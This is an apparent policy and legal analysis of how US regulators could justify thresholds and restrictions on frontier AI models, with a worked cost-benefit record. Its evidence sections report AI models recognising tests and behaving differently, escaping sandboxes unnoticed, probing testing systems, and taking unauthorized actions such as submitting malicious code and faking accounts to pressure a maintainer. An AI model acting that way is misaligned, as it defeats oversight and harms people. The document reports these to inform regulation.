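Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If the bill's method of counting gives similar totals, most of those models would fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models was above the threshold, but the Secretary could not use his emergency power against the models below it.

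Kaplan's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 would miss dangerous models, but computing power may still be a useful proxy. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A regulator could use a low threshold to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide which ones to restrict. A threshold that only triggers testing would be easier to defend because a mistake would burden developers less. The July bill uses the same number to decide who must publish a report on a new model and whose model the Secretary may shut down.

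To raise the threshold to 10^27, the Under Secretary would need evidence that models between the current threshold and the new one were not dangerous. Safety groups could cite any capable model in that range as evidence against her. She would also need to explain the change under *Fox*. She would have trouble meeting both parts of the standard, because if some models above a line are harmless and some below it are dangerous, no single number will include every dangerous model and exclude every safe one. A court would probably accept a reasonable compromise if she acknowledged that it was one.

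### The export-control order against Anthropic

The government has already restricted AI models because of their risks, without a law written for that purpose. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to let federal agencies examine advanced models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

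The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license to export a particular product. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and was sent after researchers discovered that users could bypass the models' safeguards. That discovery is evidence of a weakness and might well support a finding of danger, but to make that finding an agency would also have to explain what people could do once the safeguards were gone, how likely they were to do it, and whether other available models already offered the same help.

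In an ordinary APA case, a judge could have asked for that explanation, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most government actions under it from the APA's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the government went entirely beyond its powers. Anthropic might have argued, for example, that letting customers abroad query a model on servers in the United States does not export it. But judges rarely accept claims that the government exceeded its powers when Congress has barred ordinary review. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass. *Loper Bright* would also help less than usual, because it interpreted the APA's judicial review provisions, from which most of these actions are exempt.

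The exemption therefore protects an export-control order from arbitrary-and-capricious review, but it doesn't improve the reasoning behind the order. Since Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, we can infer little from the order about whether a court would have accepted the government's evidence.

The government has obtained similar results by asking. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch in July. When a company agrees to such a request, a court has no order to review and often no written finding. In *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a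 model's risk to national security were opaque. The administration had still not published its framework when Conner wrote in October.

The July FRONTIER Act would partly end this practice. It would make the emergency process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order that bypassed the process. But an official could avoid this requirement by relying mainly on a different danger, such as espionage. The clause also protects only frontier models, which excludes any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The government could still use export controls against an excluded model with almost no judicial review, while the developer of a frontier model would get a hearing and a written finding.

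### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Another dispute between Anthropic and the government did produce rulings. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might tamper with what the government buys. It did so under two laws, and the courts disagreed about the results.

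In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by a 2-1 vote. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

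The two courts were answering different questions. A retaliation claim concerns the government's motive, so the government can lose even if a real risk exists. The procurement law in the D.C. Circuit case lets judges overturn a designation that is arbitrary or that lacks substantial support in the record, including any classified information the government gives the court. It also defines the risk broadly, to cover sabotage or manipulation of a product that "any person" may carry out. The statute in the California case refers to "an adversary," a term that is harder to apply to an American company that had openly asked for contract terms.

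The D.C. Circuit's ruling offers an AI regulator little reassurance. Nearly every developer can change its own models, so the government's argument required little evidence about Claude in particular. The ruling also concerned what the Pentagon buys, and judges defer heavily to the military on that subject. A regulator that kept a model from the public based on a finding that it might help kill 50 people would need evidence about that model's abilities and how people would use them.

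The California ruling is a more useful warning. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the reason was contrived. If officials publicly attack a company and then restrict its model, the company will argue that the risk finding is a pretext. A regulator can protect itself by applying the same tests to every developer and completing them before anyone announces a decision.

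### State regulators

States have gone further than Congress in passing laws, but those laws mostly require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires this of large developers and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. State officials can't change the threshold, but the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends updates to the legislature. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious incidents, can make rules that accept certain federal reporting requirements in place of the state's. New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with somewhat broader power to write rules.

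Whether these laws survive depends partly on Congress. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of this provision. The July bill was narrower, barring states from imposing new obligations on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary named the California and New York laws and an Illinois law as targets.

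State courts apply their own versions of arbitrariness review. In California, an agency must show, with substantial evidence in the rulemaking file, that a regulation is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. New York courts generally require only that a rule have a rational basis, but they are strict about who makes policy. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the health board had made a choice that belonged to elected legislators. A developer could raise the same objection if the new office chose an acceptable probability of catastrophe without guidance from the legislature.

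## A worked record for a catastrophic-risk threshold

No proposal in Congress clearly sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so the rule in this example is invented. Suppose Congress tells an agency to keep the risk from the most capable AI models at an acceptable level and to consider cost. The agency then issues a rule that caps each covered model's chance of contributing to an event that kills a million people at 1 in 100,000 per year. Developers expect to spend $2 billion a year on testing, security and safeguards to comply, and they sue.

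### When the rule pays for itself

The agency needs a dollar value for the deaths it hopes to prevent. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the current value of a statistical life at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as $14.1 million. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million. At $14.1 million each, a million deaths are a loss of $14.1 trillion. Dividing the $2 billion cost by that loss gives 0.000142, so the rule must lower the chance of the event by about 1 in 7,000 a year to break even.

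Whether the rule can do that depends on the baseline, the yearly chance of the event without the rule. If the rule brings the chance down to exactly 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Baseline chance per year | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $140.9 billion | $138.9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 1 in 6,600 | $2.0 billion | About zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | –$0.7 billion |
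| 1 in 100,000 | Zero | –$2.0 billion |

The value assigned to a life affects the result much less than the baseline risk does. HHS also publishes a low value of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. With the low value, the rule still passes at a baseline of 1 in 1,000. With the high value, it still fails at 1 in 10,000, though only by about $65 million. At a baseline of 1 in 1,000, the rule needs to remove only a seventh of the risk to pay for itself, but at 1 in 10,000 it fails even if it eliminates the risk.

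In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance that set a higher value for children's lives, citing weak supporting evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to reach a desired result. A higher value for deaths in a catastrophe could raise the same problems. Even the standard value may not always be safe, since The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* describes growing pressure on a decades-old consensus. The agency can protect itself by also reporting the cost per life saved, which is about $2 million at a baseline of 1 in 1,000 and $22 million at 1 in 10,000.

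Leaving out victims abroad could change the result. Circular A-4 tells agencies to concentrate on people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately. If only a tenth of the million victims lived in the United States, the benefit at a baseline of 1 in 1,000 would drop to $1.4 billion and the rule would fail.

The agency also has to decide how to combine the risks of different models, because the limit applies to each model but the benefit depends on all of them. If two models each carry a 1-in-10,000 risk and the risks add up, the benefit doubles to $2.5 billion and the rule passes. Accident risks from separate models may well add up, but the risks of deliberate misuse may not, because an attacker who can choose between two equally useful models needs only one.

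The rule would be harder to justify for smaller disasters. The July FRONTIER Act starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and 50 deaths count as a loss of $705 million. A $2 billion rule would have to prevent almost three such events a year. Disasters that frequent would soon appear in accident statistics, so the agency could not just assume them.

### Expert judgment

The agency therefore needs evidence that the baseline risk is higher than about 1 in 6,600. The highest figures come from expert judgment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, uses two figures for the chance of catastrophe, 75% and 25%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI advances at full speed for 18 months. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the 75% would fall to about 40%.

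At such odds, almost any effective safety rule would have benefits greater than its costs. But the paper presents these figures as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates of the risk, so the agency could not cite it for a baseline. The 40% figure would also embarrass the agency, because it is tens of thousands of times higher than the limit even though it is for a system much like the invented rule.

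The agency could question experts itself. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Few such studies exist for AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks and found that human experts had assessed only one in a Delphi study, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company.

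The experts would not have to agree for the rule to break even. Suppose the agency asks seven, and six think the risk is already below the limit while one puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average benefit is about $2 billion, enough for the rule to break even. But averaging also lets one outlier determine the result. If one expert in a hundred says 25% a year and the other 99 say zero, the average benefit is $35 billion. Developers would challenge the choice of experts, so the agency should publish its selection criteria in advance and also show the result without the most extreme answers.

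### Trials with novices

Many governments and companies worry that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the others could use only the internet.

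Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect, so it does not show that AI was useless. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

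To turn this into a baseline, the agency would need to know how likely an attack is without AI, and no such trial can measure that. Suppose the chance is 1 in 5,000 a year, and AI multiplies it by 1.32. AI then adds about 6 chances in 100,000, and the rule fails because it needs about 15. At the upper end of the interval, AI adds 27 chances in 100,000 and the rule passes. At the lower end, AI makes an attack less likely. The best trial available is therefore compatible with the rule passing or failing, even after the agency has assumed the chance of an attack without AI, which is the hardest number to estimate.

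Tests on a computer give a different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Developers would say that the laboratory trial is closer to a real attack. The agency could answer that the computer tests measure knowledge, the laboratory trial measures practical skill, and an attacker needs both. It would still have to explain why results from older models apply to current ones, because a laboratory trial takes months and several more capable models have come out since the summer of 2025.

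### Tests of the models

An agency can test a model much faster than it can run a trial with people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues report that no model released before 2026 completed the whole attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation.

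These numbers are imprecise, since two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Models also did better when testers let them work for longer, with no sign of a ceiling, so a low score might only mean that the testers stopped too early. The tests used a simulated network, so they did not measure harm to patients or power stations. To estimate deaths from a test score, the agency needs further assumptions, as EPA did to estimate risks to people from studies of rats.

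Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in one test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

The 96% does not show that the model's suspicion made it behave better. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It adds that Anthropic has hardly estimated how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

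This makes good results weaker evidence than bad ones. If the agency treats good behavior in tests as proof of a low baseline, safety groups will cite the 96%. Bad behavior is harder to explain away, because a model that misbehaves while it suspects a test is unlikely to be hiding better behavior. High skill scores are open to a different objection, that the model may have cheated. AISI describes a model that, given a cyber test made impossible by a configuration error, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

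The tests also bear on how much the rule would achieve. Developers would comply partly by monitoring their models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives figures from AISI's simulated sandboxes, which are supposed to contain a model. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The agency would have to say which percentage it was using and why.

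The evidence on safeguards against misuse is more encouraging. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they still found some way around the safeguards on every system they tested.

### Risk models

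A quantitative risk model would connect these pieces. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method in six steps, from defining a scenario to adding up the results. Anterola and colleagues use it with a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. For an attack with several stages, they multiply the chances of getting through each one, so small changes compound quickly. If an attack has six stages and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of passing all six triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%.

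For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of access control reduces the danger, and that they assumed AI does not help defenders. If better defenses canceled three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the added cost would fall to $30.7 billion a year.

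The researchers, who favor numerical thresholds, decline to give a number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. This is a serious problem for the invented rule, since a biological attack is one of the likelier ways for a model to help kill a million people. Developers will ask how the agency could put a number on the danger when these researchers would not.

The cyber model might help the agency in an unplanned way. About $18 billion of the $67.9 billion in harm comes from the more sophisticated attackers. If the safeguards developers installed to comply with the rule also prevented 11% of that $18 billion, this benefit alone would cover the rule's $2 billion cost. But it would be an ancillary benefit, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether those count. Developers would also argue that a rule against cybercrime would look quite different.

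The agency could also borrow a method from insurers. *Dark Speculation* (2025) estimates separately how often AI catastrophes happen and how large the losses are, as insurers do for other disasters. This method would give the agency a range of losses instead of a single event with a million deaths. It would not supply the missing data, and the paper quotes the complaint that machine learning research has no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk.

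### Incidents and developers' own reports

A few years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about the baseline. At the usual 95% confidence level, ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 6,600 would take about 20,000 years without a catastrophe.

Near misses are more common, but their rate depends on the denominator the agency uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. The fourth was in transcripts with internet access that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes the rate 1 in 120 million.

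The rate was far higher in AISI's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the normal cyber safeguards were off. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. These incidents are good evidence that models sometimes ignore their limits, but to derive a baseline from them, the agency would also need to estimate the probability that such an incident leads to a million deaths.

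Developers know their models best, but their published reports rarely contain probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pervasively pursues aims its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely." It supports this partly with claims that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely." Readers cannot tell whether these words mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The outside check was also limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company redacted nothing.

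### The documents in the record

None of this evidence fixes the baseline to within a factor of ten, and a factor of ten decides whether the rule pays for itself. The agency can still build a respectable record if it treats the uncertainty as something to explain. It would prepare the documents in roughly this order:

| Document | Strongest challenge | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memorandum | "Acceptable" does not allow a limit this strict | Argue for the best reading, and find that the agency would choose the same limit under the developers' reading |
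| Test results | Models act differently when they suspect a test | Run each test in more and less realistic versions, and report the difference |
| Expert study | The agency picked alarmed experts | Publish the selection criteria, every answer and the result without the extremes |
| Risk model, with data and code | The baseline is a guess inside a formula | Give a range, show which inputs matter most, and explain what happens if the estimate is wrong, as the NRC did in *Baltimore Gas* |
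| Reasons for the limit | Nothing favors 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10,000 | Compare limits in other industries and the deaths expected at each level |
| Cost-benefit analysis | The rule fails at a baseline of 1 in 10,000 | Publish the breakeven baseline, defend a higher one, and use the same figures throughout, which the SEC did not do in *Business Roundtable* |
| Study of alternatives | Mandatory testing would cost less | Estimate the risk that each alternative leaves, so that none goes undiscussed like the airbags in *State Farm* |
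| Responses to comments | The agency ignored a better way to measure the risk | Try the method or explain why it would not work |
| Final statement of reasons | The number will soon be out of date | Set a review date and name the evidence that would change the number |

The agency should publish everything in the first seven rows with the proposed rule. Developers will have supplied some of the test data in confidence, so the agency needs versions of that data that outsiders can check.

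The risk model is the weakest document. The agency's best argument is that several imperfect sources all suggest the risk is rising. Models can now complete attacks that none could complete in 2025, they sometimes act outside their limits, and monitoring them is getting harder. The D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of cumulative case for leaded gasoline, but the studies in that case concerned lead in people's blood. The evidence here supports the claim that the risk is rising better than it supports any particular number. A judge could uphold the rule on this record if the test is only whether the agency made a reasoned judgment, but probably not if the agency must show evidence that the baseline is above 1 in 6,600.

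The limit itself is easier to defend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in Britain's nuclear industry a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable," and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable." The agency's limit falls between the two. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* converts this to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight, which is close to the agency's limit.

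Safety groups could object to both comparisons because an airliner carries only a few hundred people, and because a model at the limit could be expected to kill ten people a year on average. They would want a stricter limit for a far larger disaster. Developers would answer that aviation regulators can check their figure against millions of flights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and recommends that regulators set one through public deliberation. A court would probably treat the choice of limit as a policy judgment, provided the agency answered both objections.

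The agency might also add a safety margin, for example by requiring developers to show a risk of no more than 1 in a million, so that a tenfold error would still leave them within the limit. The EU's code of practice for developers requires such margins to allow for uncertain assessments, according to Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models. In the United States the agency would have to base the size of the margin on an analysis of the likely errors, because EPA lost a case over sewage sludge when it called a stricter number a safety margin without doing such an analysis.

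### Three ways to write the threshold

The agency could avoid some of these problems by limiting something other than the probability of catastrophe.

| | Probability limit | Capability limit | Computing-power proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency measures | Estimated chance of the event | Performance on a set test | Operations used in training |
| When a developer knows the result | After a long and disputed assessment | After testing | Before training |
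| Main weakness in court | No reliable way to tell which models comply | Weak link between the test and deaths | Even weaker link to deaths |

A probability limit addresses what the public cares about, but nobody can measure the probability directly. To show by observation alone that a model's yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 years of use without the event. Whichever side had the burden of proof would therefore usually lose, because hardly any developers could prove compliance and the agency could rarely prove a violation.

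Companies already use capability limits, mostly stated in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern but gives an enforcer nothing to measure. One company's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. Different wording also leads to different requirements. When GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview showed similar hacking skills, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards, while Anthropic's had no cyber threshold.

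Anterola and colleagues propose a common limit that a regulator could enforce. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing AISI's 32-step attack is statistically distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget and a number of attempts announced in advance. Under their formula, a single success is enough, so the number of attempts acts as a hidden threshold. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the requirement in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 300, so the agency would have to justify the number it chose.

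They also argue that the limit does not depend on their estimate of harm, because the first successful attack marks a real change in what models can do. That might not satisfy a court, because a change in capability is not yet a danger. The agency would still need the risk model to connect the two, but it would no longer need a precise probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes capability limits as poorly suited to risks that do not show up in a model's performance. A model that hides its aims would be one example.

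Computing power is the easiest to measure but the hardest to connect to harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers can estimate it before training begins, but a fixed number such as 10^26 operations soon goes out of date. Citing existing government thresholds would not be enough to justify a new one, because they differ. EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, while President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. An agency would have to explain why its own number was better than one ten times lower.

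The agency's rule would be easiest to defend if it used all three for different purposes. Computing power could determine which developers have to test their models, with a clause that covers unusually capable models below the line. The test results could determine which models need stronger safeguards. The probability estimate would then help justify the capability limit, and no developer would have to prove a number that nobody can measure. The agency would still need to show that the rule was worth $2 billion a year, but a mistake in the estimate would no longer affect which models were legal.

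### Whether a court would stop the rule

Some AI policy researchers expect courts to block few such rules because of their cost-benefit analyses. They reason that most lawsuits are decided on procedure or legal authority, and that judges who look at the economics mostly check whether the agency gave a reason for each choice. An agency can easily follow standard practice on matters such as discount rates. In the 2013 derivatives case, the D.C. Circuit did not require the agency to quantify the benefit of preventing a financial crisis. Sunstein has speculated that even a $600 million rule against such crises could survive without that estimate.

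Later decisions support part of this. The court in *Huntsman* upheld EPA's disputed cancer model, and in the buyback case even the Fifth Circuit did not require a number for everything.

But the optimists also assume that agencies will get the basics right, and since 2023 several have not. The Consumer Product Safety Commission used the wrong prices for window blinds, and the SEC ignored suggestions it had asked for. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court found a gap in EPA's reasoning about cost-effectiveness that four Justices thought no commenter had raised. Those agencies had decades of rulemaking experience, which a new AI regulator would lack.

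Judges may seldom study an agency's economics, but developers facing $2 billion a year in costs would hire experts to make sure the judges did. The buyback decision would help those experts, because Judge Smith reasoned that concern about a harm should depend on how likely and how serious it is. In the Fifth Circuit, the developers would first question the baseline. If Congress sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the agency could rely on the derivatives case, but it would have to explain why it could not estimate the benefit when it had published a risk model that estimated it.

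The rule might also fail before it reached a court, because the White House would review the analysis first. Officials there who disliked the rule would need only to point to the row of the analysis's table in which the rule loses $700 million a year.
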